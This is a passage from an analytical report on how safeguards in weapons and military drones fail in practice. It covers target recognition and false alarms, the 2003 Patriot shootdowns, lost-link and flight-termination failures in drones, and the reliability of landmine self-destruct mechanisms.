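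The paperwork for kill boxes has been less reliable than the doctrine suggests. From 2005 the manuals assumed that command software would handle kill boxes under their own code. But the Air Force's main planning system stayed on a 2004 data format that lacked the code, so units improvised, and the officials responsible for the manuals did not discover the problem until 2020. The 2014 and 2018 editions contained instructions that nobody could carry out in the digital systems. A test in 2021 produced a format that works, but staff at every level still have to track by hand which boxes are open. Even though the order gives an exact expiry time, whether a particular headquarters acts on it depends partly on somebody updating a list.

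Writers on autonomous weapons use "kill box" more loosely. CNAS applies it to any prescribed area that a weapon searches for targets. In this sense, a kill box is also a geofence, because the weapon may attack only inside it.

### What a weapon can recognise

A weapon with a target-class restriction compares its sensor readings with a stored library of signatures, such as the frequency of a radar or the sound of a propeller, and does not attack without a match. Sensors cannot directly measure whether something belongs to the category the commander wants to hit, such as "enemy warships" or "enemy air defences", so designers choose a signature that those targets usually have. How well this works depends on what else in the area has the same signature.

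The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, uses a radar's own transmission as its target signature. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attack without supervision, according to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the Harpy is unlikely to mistake one for a target. But the transmission does not show who is standing beside the antenna, and if both sides have bought the same model, it may not show whose radar it is. The signature also remains during a ceasefire, because air-defence crews have good reason to keep their radars on in case fighting resumes. A crew can protect itself by switching off the radar, but that gives the attacker much of what it wanted. In a later version, the Harop, the manufacturer put a person back in charge of selecting targets, according to Scharre's 2014 *Autonomy,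 "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*.

The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine that held a torpedo instead of an explosive charge. It was anchored in deep water, where it used sonar to listen for submarines, filtered out surface ships, and released the torpedo when a sound matched a submarine's. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low. Much of the reason is that hardly any civilian craft travel deep under water and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. Keeping friendly submarines away suggests that the Navy did not want to rely on the mine to distinguish them from Soviet ones.

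The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the Navy began to deploy in 1982, had a harder task because its target, a ship far beyond the horizon, kept moving. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it began to search the area that the ship could have reached. This area grows with the square of the time since the sighting. A ship that makes 30 knots could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its last known position after an hour and a half. After three hours the circle is four times as large, and it probably contains more uninvolved ships. By the time TASM was in service, the Navy had cut the usual delay between a sighting and the report reaching the firing ship from several hours to less than one, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a naval history blog post that relies largely on a book by Norman Friedman.

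TASM had a receiver that searched for radar transmissions typical of the intended target and a radar of its own that locked on to an echo. The receiver could not detect a ship with its radars off, though crews tend to switch them on when they detect an incoming missile. An echo indicates a large metal object on the water but is weak evidence that the object is a destroyer rather than a freighter.

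Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation in which crews fired 139 of these missiles. Seventeen hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. Hitting a Soviet ship about half the time was not bad if the aim was to sink Soviet ships in general, but the built-in limits performed less well. About one in ten of the missiles that hit any ship hit a neutral one, inside the search area and after whatever checks the seeker made.

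In 1981, before the TASM entered service, the congressional auditor GAO called for an assessment of how well the Navy could target ships beyond the horizon. The Navy took the last TASMs off its warships in 1994, according to CSIS. The end of the Cold War had removed the Soviet fleet as a likely target. Naval officers also told Scharre that nobody had ever quite understood how to use the missile, because captains did not know where to fire it without good information about where the Soviet ships were.

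### Why rare targets cause false alarms

Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of true targets and wrongly flags only 1% of other objects. Suppose also that 1 object in 200 in the search area is a target. Among 200 objects there is then one target, which it flags with a probability of 0.95, and 199 other objects, of which it flags about two. The share of its detections that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 1.99) ≈ 32%.

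If only 32% of a recogniser's flags are correct because targets are rare, a munition that attacks the first object it flags would hit the wrong thing about two times in three. Where 1 object in 5 is a target, about 96% of the same recogniser's flags are correct. In the first case, finding every target would raise the 32% only to 33%, whereas cutting the share of non-targets it flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 83%. Buyers who ask only how many tanks the software finds therefore overlook its rate of wrong flags, which matters more.

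The choice of area affects the result as much as the software does. Most of the vehicles in a box drawn around an armoured column in empty desert are targets, while most of those in a box of the same size around a town are cars. If the column leaves after launch, the order is out of date, but the recogniser will go on flagging about 1% of whatever remains. Every one of those detections will be wrong, even though the recogniser has no fault.

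A weapon that searches a larger area or for longer examines more objects, so it also makes more false detections. After the 1991 war, US engineers developed LOCAAS, a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library. The tests went well, but CNAS writes that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have cost more money and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

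### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Both cases show what can go wrong when a weapon sorts objects into classes, although each battery was under its crew's control.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight for the battery. The programmers had based the criteria for this class on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria "very broad", and the descending jet met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria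 should have been based only on the known missile threat from Iraq.

Two checks could still have saved the aircraft. The Patriot sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. A simpler IFF code was also in use, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators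 found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, a command centre agreed, and a second battery reached the same conclusion seconds later. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". As with the telephone lines in Omaha in 1961, matching reports are strong evidence only if they are independent. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) attributes the false missile track to radar interference, which may well have affected more than one radar.

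Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, also describes how the missiles were launched. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The Central Command summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch. Either way, people were supervising and could have aborted the missiles in flight, but nobody in the room knew there was a reason to. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted them, which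 Hawley considers hindsight.

Much of this is explained by how heavily friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days of fighting, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two wrongly destroyed aircraft in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%. Yet Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by US units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. The arithmetic is the same as in the recogniser example, but with much better accuracy and much rarer targets.

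The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, because the Army had trained them to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown the misclassifications before the war, but that developers never fully fixed the problem and the crews' training did not include warnings about it.

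Critics of autonomous weapons argue that such errors are inherent in the machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises their argument that computers lack the human judgment needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, so better decisions by commanders cannot fix the problem. CNAS counters with an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, where misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. The Patriot cases don't settle the dispute, because software made the first error and people accepted it. But they weaken the common assumption that a person watching the screen will catch the software's errors, at least when that person has one minute and the same faulty data.

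Newer equipment has not removed the problem. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both pairs of aviators survived. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF and data links had been failing for weeks, its crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and its system showed the jets as "unknown" before someone misidentified one as an anti-ship missile. Radio calls that reached the commanders included "Stop shooting at us", and the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

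## What does a military drone do when it loses its link, and when has that failed?

Crews of large military drones often lose the radio or satellite connection to their aircraft, which is called a lost link. The Washington Post's *War zones*, an investigation of major US drone crashes between 2001 and 2013, reported that most interruptions last a few seconds and do no harm. Several pilots told accident investigators that they rarely became nervous until the link had been down for some minutes.

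A military drone's uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and its return link carries video and flight data to the crew. If only the return link fails, the crew cannot see what the aircraft is doing, though commands may still reach it. If the uplink fails, the aircraft has to fly itself, following instructions stored beforehand. This lost-link procedure governs where the aircraft flies, not what it may attack, but it depends on the same parts as the limits on a weapon: a timer, a stored position and an automatic action.

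### The Shadow's procedure, step by step

The US Army's RQ-7 Shadow is a small reconnaissance drone. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* gives the rules for flying it in US airspace reserved for the purpose. Before launch, the crew stores the lost-link procedure in the flight plan, including the position of a "Holding and Ditch Point" where the aircraft can come down.

If the uplink fails, the Shadow flies on as before for 15 seconds. It then heads straight for the holding point, at 2,000 feet above the ground or its assigned altitude, whichever is lower, and circles there. The crew can retake control if the uplink returns. If it does not return within an hour, the engine stops and a parachute opens. The wording does not make clear whether the hour starts when the uplink fails or when the aircraft reaches the holding point.

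The 15-second delay keeps brief interruptions from ending a mission. An hour gives the crew time to restart a computer or repair an antenna, but it helps only if the aircraft has an hour of fuel left. The procedure brings the aircraft to between 500 and 2,000 feet because the parachute system, which is the last step, does not work outside that range.

The rules also cover what happens if the procedure fails. If the aircraft flies away, the crew must give air traffic controllers its last known position, direction and altitude, and the time until its fuel runs out. The controllers can then estimate how far it might get.

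### Going home or carrying on

According to the Post, most large drones that lose their link normally circle until it returns and, in the worst case, fly back to their launch base. The armed MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, follow an "emergency mission", a stored route for use when contact fails. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 Reaper accident, the flight computer first waits for a set time. If the aircraft is low, it then climbs on a heading chosen in advance, usually in line with the runway, before starting the emergency mission. If the uplink returns at any point, the computer cancels the procedure and the crew regains control.

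The stored route is an order that can become outdated. A route that was safe at takeoff may no longer be safe once the pilot has flown the aircraft to the other side of a mountain range. Artillery may start firing across the route, or another country may close its airspace. Someone has to keep updating the route throughout the flight, which can last longer than one crew's shift, because nobody can correct it after the link fails.

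Returning home saves an expensive aircraft, but it lets an enemy drive the aircraft away by jamming the link. Waiting and then opening a parachute would be worse over hostile ground, because an hour of jamming would let the enemy capture the drone largely intact. The parachute rule suits training areas at home, where the main danger is to people below and to other aircraft.

A third option is to continue the mission. For a reconnaissance drone, this may only mean finishing a planned route and returning with its images. An armed drone that goes on to attack needs delegated authority to engage, as do some of the strike drones that Russia and Ukraine have built to keep flying when jammed.

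### Flight termination

Test ranges need a way to stop aircraft and missiles that may not work as designed. A safety officer other than the pilot follows the aircraft on a map that shows the edge of the safe area. If it heads for the edge and does not respond to its crew, the officer sends a coded radio command. Depending on the design, this stops the engine, forces the aircraft into a dive, opens a parachute or sets off an explosive charge.

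The officer has to act well before the aircraft reaches the edge, because it keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft that loses all lift at 2,000 metres takes about 20 seconds to hit the ground. At 100 metres a second it travels 2 km in that time, and each five seconds of delay adds 500 metres. With a parachute, wind is the main problem. Descending from 600 metres at 6 metres a second takes 100 seconds, and a wind of 10 metres a second carries the aircraft 1 km in that time. This may be one reason for the 2,000-foot ceiling on the Shadow's parachute.

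The Shadow's parachute can open automatically as well as on command, because a termination command, like a recall signal, may not arrive. It opens automatically after a catastrophic failure, after the loss of the uplink, or when the aircraft leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene.

Range engineers try to keep the termination system independent of the flight controls, with its own receiver, antenna and battery. They are most likely to need it when the aircraft's computer, power supply or radio has failed, and the failure of any shared part could disable both systems. For example, if the flight controls fail on 1 flight in 1,000 and a separate termination system fails on 1 in 100, both fail on 1 flight in 100,000. But if half the flight-control failures come from a battery that also powers the termination system, both fail on about 1 flight in 2,000.

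Independent equipment adds weight and cost, and every extra trigger can destroy a healthy aircraft by mistake. The Predator's designers kept it light and cheap, with one engine, one alternator and one propeller. The Post reported that most large drones did not even carry a backup battery for the transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, because of the extra weight.

A pilot with a working link can also end a flight deliberately. Six times between 2006 and 2012, US pilots flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides because, under military guidelines, this was considered safer than trying to reach an airfield and risking a crash on someone.

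### Procedures that did not start

A lost-link procedure can fail in four ways. It may never start, it may contain wrong instructions, it may start at the wrong moment and cause an accident, or the fault that cut the link may also disable the procedure.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, near its base at Patuxent River in Maryland. The software should have made it land, but the helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around Washington. The crew then restored the link and landed it safely at a nearby airfield. Phelps, in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, reported that the Navy had found and corrected a software fault. A programming error therefore kept the procedure from starting, which shows that failure to start and faulty programming can overlap. Entering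 the wrong route would be a different error, because the procedure would start as intended but take the aircraft to the wrong place.

A Shadow made a longer unplanned flight on 31 January 2017, when soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched it for training and it lost its connection almost at once. According to Flying, it did not carry out its automatic return and flew for more than five hours across Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado. Ten days later someone found it in a tree near Evergreen, outside Denver, about 630 miles from its launch site. *A Military Drone Took A 600-Mile Joyride Across the U.S* (Vanian, 2017) gives the aircraft's normal range as 77 miles, which is presumably the reach of its radio link, since it had enough fuel to fly much farther.

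Under the published procedure, the turn towards the holding point, the one-hour timer and the boundary of the training area should all have limited this flight, ending it early. None did. This suggests that all three depended on something that failed, perhaps the computer that should have recognised the lost link. The altitude may also have mattered. Vanian writes that the drone must have climbed above 12,000 feet to cross several mountain ranges, and for parts of the flight it was probably too high above the ground for the parachute system to work. But the aircraft was a newer version than the one in the published rules, and the Army did not explain what had happened.

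Soldiers searched for the aircraft in Arizona and found nothing, and the Army concluded that it had probably disintegrated nearby, Stars and Stripes reported. The Army announced this a week before the wreck turned up two states away. An automatic safeguard can encourage this mistake, because people who expect a lost drone to come down near its base will look for it there.

Scharre, quoted in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), compared the drone to a soldier who gets lost on an exercise at Fort Huachuca. The soldier would not keep walking until he reached Colorado, since most people would notice after an hour or so that something was wrong. The drone, however, could respond only to the conditions its programmers had specified, and only if the parts that checked them were working.

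### A procedure that started on the runway

The Reaper accident of 22 August 2023 happened at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, when the procedure started at a bad moment and the link then returned at a worse one. The pilot had landed normally and pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown the uplink failed. The computer followed its rule for a link lost during takeoff or landing, which is to apply full power, climb away from the ground and try to regain contact. What followed took half a minute:

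| Seconds after touchdown | Event | Throttle lever in the ground station | Engine setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch the runway | Idle | Idle |
| 3 | The uplink fails and the automatic climb begins | Idle | Full power |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off | Idle | Full power |
| 18 | The uplink returns | Idle | Idle |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls and begins to fall | Idle | Idle |
| 29 | The pilot applies full power and pulls the nose up steeply | Full power | Full power |
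| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway | Full power | Full power |

The lever was still where the pilot had set it for landing. When the uplink returned, the engine followed that outdated setting, although the aircraft was now climbing and needed full power. The automatic climb had worked as designed for 15 seconds, and the aircraft would probably have survived if the link had stayed down a little longer.

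When a Reaper's uplink fails, the standard procedure is for the pilot either to match the lever to the automatic setting or to switch off the ground transmitter so that the link cannot return unexpectedly. In this case the pilot did neither, and the sensor operator did not check the lever, although a loud beep and a red warning had signalled the failure. The investigating officer named the loss of the uplink and the crew's mistakes as the causes, and the overly steep climb at the end as a contributing factor. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

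There had been plenty of warning, as the crew had experienced link problems daily during the deployment. Technicians had replaced an antenna cable ten days before the accident, and later tests found the replacement damaged and close to failure. The damage had forced the crew to use antennas less suited to landing. The optical-fibre connection between the control station and its transmitter was also in poor condition. The manufacturer never worked out why the uplink came back.

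When a lost link returns, a designer could keep the pilot's controls inactive until the pilot confirms that they match the aircraft's situation. But this would delay the pilot whenever quick control is needed, for instance when a drone is heading for a hill. The same choice arises with a recall signal that reaches a weapon late, because a genuine signal can still be based on outdated information about what the weapon is doing.

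### Faults that disable the procedure too

A lost-link procedure protects well against a failure on the ground, because the aircraft and its computer still work, but much less well against a failure on board that disables both the link and the flight controls.

On 20 November 2009 an armed Predator disappeared 20 minutes after takeoff from Kandahar in Afghanistan. Searchers gave up after two days, and troops found the wreck five weeks later, seven miles from the base. The Post reported that investigators traced the crash to a short circuit in an alternator cable, which had cut all electrical power. The radio, flight computer and transponder would all have stopped together, so the aircraft could neither follow its lost-link procedure nor broadcast its position.

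Other Predators seem to have been lost in similar ways. One crashed on 21 August 2017 after its crew permanently lost contact about 90 minutes into the mission. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reported that the most likely cause was a failure of the aircraft's primary control module. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the officer investigating a September 2012 crash thought a total power failure was possible but could not establish its cause.

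Without a wreck, investigators can rarely tell whether the lost-link procedure started. A Predator lost in May 2009 never returned to base, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records that searchers found neither the aircraft nor a crash site. Another vanished in July 2011 with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

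The clearest example of this uncertainty is the loss of a Predator on 4 September 2017. Sixteen hours into the flight, a new crew had been in the cockpit for less than a minute when it lost all contact with the aircraft at 13,000 feet. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concludes that the Predator should have flown its preset emergency mission. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter checked the last known position and the emergency route but could not find the aircraft. It may have crashed at once, failed to start the procedure, or followed a different route from the one the crew expected. The control station's data logs recorded no fault that would show which of these happened.

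### Reapers destroyed on purpose

When a drone's own safeguards fail, another aircraft can sometimes end the flight. On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over northern Afghanistan. The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UAV Mishaps in Southwest Asia*, and Tajikistan lay ahead. After repeated attempts to restore the link failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram to shoot it down.

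The first official account was that the fighter's missile made the Reaper crash into a mountain. A year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarised a fuller account from leaked Pentagon documents, in which the missile destroyed the engine and the controller regained control at the last minute, then steered the powerless aircraft into a remote mountainside. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reports that an Air Force spokesman declined to speculate about the cause and called it the first Reaper crash due to loss of control. The aircraft did not fly home, but without a published cause we cannot tell whether its lost-link procedure never started or sent it the wrong way.

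The fighter worked as a fully independent termination system because it did not depend on the drone's receiver, computer or battery. But it had to be close enough, and its pilot had to find the drone, which nobody managed to do in other cases.

A second Reaper went down off South Korea at about 4:35 a.m. on 24 November 2025, and accounts of the loss are hard to reconcile. The 8th Fighter Wing's official statement, *MQ-9 involved in incident off the shore of Maldo-Ri Island*, mentions only an "incident" on a routine mission, with no injuries or damage to public property. Anisimova (2025) wrote in *US Air Force Shoots Down Its Own MQ-9 Drone* that the ground station lost all communication with the aircraft, the crew tried to dump its fuel, and US forces then shot it down. The article also quotes an official explanation that the Reaper was directed to a designated area over the ocean. But a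 crew cannot dump the fuel of an aircraft that receives no commands, or direct it anywhere. Perhaps the link failed only intermittently, or the stored procedure had already taken the aircraft out to sea.

The Korea Daily's *U.S. Reaper drone crashes into sea between Korea and China, cause unknown* reported only that the military may have brought the drone down deliberately. Later, Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force displays MQ-9 drone at Kunsan air base* cited a US military official who confirmed a communications failure and a deliberate descent over water. Deliberate destruction is therefore the most likely explanation, though the method and the original fault remain unclear. US and South Korean forces recovered the wreck in December.

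In a similar case, a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 was shot down over Kyiv on 4 May 2023 after its operators lost control of it, according to Drone Wars UK, which keeps a list of large military drone crashes.

### How often the procedures fail

There is no public failure rate for lost-link procedures because there is no public count of how often they start. Newspapers report the Shadow that reached Colorado, but hardly anyone reports a drone that circles for ten minutes and then resumes its mission.

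The Post counted 194 US drone crashes in the most severe category and found that links had failed or been interrupted in more than a quarter of them, or at least 49. That count includes aircraft that lost their link because they broke up in the air, and it leaves out runaway flights that ended safely, such as the Fire Scout's.

Crash rates per flight hour don't show how often a lost link leads to a crash either, because the same crash rate is consistent with very different assumptions about how often links are lost. Reapers had 3.17 severe accidents per 100,000 hours in the five years before the investigation. If a quarter of those involved a lost link, there were about 0.8 such accidents per 100,000 hours. If a Reaper has a serious lost link once every 100 hours, that makes 1,000 lost links per 100,000 hours, and about 0.08% of them lead to a severe accident. If it has one every 10,000 hours,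 there are only ten, and the failure rate is about 8%.

The number of drones affected is known for one event. On 21 July 2008, an Air Force control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. When power returned several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, and the pilots regained control of them. The third had disappeared. One failure in three is alarming for a fault that began on the ground, but it comes from a single incident that drew attention because an aircraft was lost.

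Drone Wars UK lists a Heron, flown for the European border agency Frontex, that lost its link off Crete in August 2023, two days after the accident at Kanoya. Wartime losses are now adding cases, but few details. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reported that at least 45 Reapers had been lost in the war with Iran by August. An unnamed official said that some had crashed after their communications link failed, but did not say how many or why they had not flown home.

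All these failures concerned control of the aircraft, and none of the accounts describes a drone attacking anything after losing its link. Several of the aircraft were armed, including the Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan. But a crew member has to operate a Predator's or Reaper's weapons through the link, so without it the aircraft could not attack even if it kept flying. A munition with delegated engagement authority can still attack after losing its link.

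## How often do self-destruct mechanisms fail in the field?

A landmine has no radio link, so once armed it stays dangerous until something sets it off, somebody clears it or its own expiry mechanism works. Armies have scattered many self-destructing mines, and clearance teams have found far more of them left over than the official failure rates predict. The mechanisms do fail more often than those rates suggest, but part of the gap arises because the field counts and the official rates measure different things.

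Shells and rockets also scatter submunitions, or bomblets, which are small charges meant to explode when they land. A mine that is working as planned self-destructs at the end of its wait, whereas self-destruction in a bomblet is a backup that matters only if the impact fuze has failed. Many bomblets have no self-destruct device, so their dud rate, the share that fail to explode as designed, is not evidence of how well such devices work.

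### The treaty standard

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a treaty on conventional weapons, sets the international standard for mines. Its technical annex requires states to design antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still functions after 120 days. Antipersonnel mines laid by hand must meet the same figures unless they lie in a marked, fenced and guarded area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol gives no percentages and requires these features only "to the extent feasible".

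If a designer uses the whole 10% allowance, the backup has to disable 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct. Of 10,000 mines, the limits allow 1,000 to fail to self-destruct but only 10 to still work after 120 days, so the backup has to disable the other 990.

This 1% applies to mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. Testing the backup on mines whose self-destruct mechanism works gives the right rate only if the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose the backup fails in 1% of those test mines, but in 5% of self-destruct failures a single fault has disabled both mechanisms. The backup fails in all of that 5% and in 1% of the rest, so *b* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Each mechanism passes its own test, but about 60 mines in 10,000 still work, which is six times the limit.

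When a dead battery stops a self-destruct mechanism from working, the failure is harmless because the dead battery also disables an electric fuze. Damage that causes both to fail is still dangerous if it lets heat or a blow set off the explosive without the fuze.

### Six in a million

In January 2020 the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance that a US mine would still be active after its set period at "6 in 1 million". The statement gives no test data. Victorino Mercado, the official responsible for it, applied the figure to the Gator, an air-dropped mine system, according to Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again*.

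The Pentagon's figure of 6 in a million is most likely based on proving-ground tests. According to the United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for talks in Geneva on anti-vehicle mines, testers laid 35,093 antipersonnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines, and none was live after 15 days. These tests alone can't establish a rate as low as 6 in a million, because even if the true rate were 45 in a million, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no live mine among the 66,258. To rule out a rate above 6 in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need about 500,000 mines without a failure. The Pentagon presumably combined tests with a calculation, perhaps by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, which is valid only if they fail independently.

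Official figures for self-destruction alone also differ. The 2002 paper gives a reliability of 99.9999%, or one failure in a million. In the same year, the Pentagon told the congressional auditor that the figure was 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). GAO also quotes the Army's 1998 field manual, which states that 2–5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

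For a field of 10,000 mines, these rates give the following expected numbers:

| Rate | What it describes | Mines out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 1 million | Still active after the set period (Pentagon, 2020) | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Failed to self-destruct (Pentagon, 2002) | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Still functioning after 120 days (treaty limit) | 10 |
| 1% | Comparison rate | 100 |
| 2–5% | Failed to self-destruct (Army manual) | 200–500 |
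| 10% | Failed to self-destruct within 30 days (treaty limit) | 1,000 |

An expected 0.06 means that about one such minefield in 17 would contain an active mine. At 1%, practically every minefield would contain dozens.

### Gulf War mines

US forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the Gulf War of 1991 and reported using 117,634, nearly all of them Gators. All the mines used had self-destruct timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Their effect on the enemy is unknown. When GAO asked for evidence of Iraqi casualties, destroyed equipment or restricted movement, the services had none, but they also had no evidence either way on whether Iraqi troops ever encountered the mines.

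After the war, Kuwait paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. The company reported 1,977 dud US mines there. The entire war should have left about 12 duds at the Pentagon's rate of one in 10,000, and fewer than one at a rate of 6 in a million.

CMS staff treated the mines as dangerous. Some told GAO they had experienced explosions more than a year after the war that they thought were Gators going off for no apparent reason, perhaps because of the heat. Every battery should have been dead for months by then, so if they were right, a mine that can no longer work as designed can still explode and kill someone.

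The Department of Defense objected to a draft of the report, mainly because it thought GAO was speculating. GAO had suggested in the draft that US mines might have caused some of 142 American casualties from explosions of uncertain origin. The Pentagon said there was no evidence for this and that unexploded bomblets could just as easily have caused some of the casualties blamed on mines. It also called the CMS data unreliable, because the company had misidentified munitions and confused the names of mine systems. CMS had counted 746 duds of the RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432. It had also reported evidence that mines were used to attack an aircraft, which the Pentagon said is not how mines work.

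The Pentagon also objected to the report's approach. GAO had noted that no Gator mine was known to have destroyed a Scud missile, but the Pentagon said the mines were there to hinder the launch vehicles. It complained that a long discussion of unexploded bomblets made mines look less reliable and more dangerous to US troops than they were. It also said GAO had set out to study minefields that mix anti-tank and antipersonnel mines but had instead written about a single war. For these reasons, it did not accept the report as an objective analysis of whether mines are useful, and it recommended four other studies and a Senate hearing record.

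GAO clarified parts of its text but rejected the criticism. It said most of its data came from the Pentagon, which had offered no other figures for the duds in Kuwait. The Pentagon's manager for mines had visited the clearance and judged the company's records thorough and accurate, and the Army had used the same counts in a study to estimate clearance costs. GAO also said it had never meant to assess the general usefulness of mines, and that the member of Congress who requested the report had agreed to its scope.

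The RAAM discrepancy is serious because the count includes more RAAM duds than there were RAAMs. But excluding all RAAMs still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected 12. A better defence is that most of the mines found had never armed. The United States paper states that clearance teams later found 1% of the mines used in the Gulf, and that these were harmless because they had broken and never activated. It puts the number used at 165,030, some 47,000 more than the services reported to GAO.

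GAO's own report partly supports this defence. In Gator tests, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the antipersonnel mines that survived the landing failed to arm. At those rates, the Gators dropped in the war would have left about 4,000 unarmed mines, and CMS found 1,046 Gators in its sector. The electronic signal that helps to arm a mine also starts its self-destruct timer, so a mine that never received the signal would not blow itself up. The treaty's percentages also exclude such mines, because they count only activated ones.

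The 1,977 duds are therefore weak evidence about the self-destruct mechanism unless we know how many had armed. However, the US paper overstates its case when it claims that the mines beat every treaty requirement tenfold even in the worst case. A 1% self-destruct failure rate would be a tenth of the permitted 10%, but if all those mines could still function after 120 days, their share would be ten times the permitted 1 in 1,000.

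Some tests found mines that were still dangerous. In tests of 564 mines from the Volcano, another scattering system, 66 failed in some way. GAO lists 24 that had not armed, one that exploded late and one dud that could still explode. One such dud is too few to calculate a rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding of no live mines among 66,258, unless the testers defined a live mine differently. In Gator tests, one anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

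According to a joint report on lessons from the war, quoted by GAO, American commanders "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because these might kill their own troops. A timer protects troops only if they know where the mines are and when they expire. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, and ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. A Pentagon fact sheet says the locations and timer settings were "next to impossible to obtain" and pass on.

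### Bomblets without self-destruction

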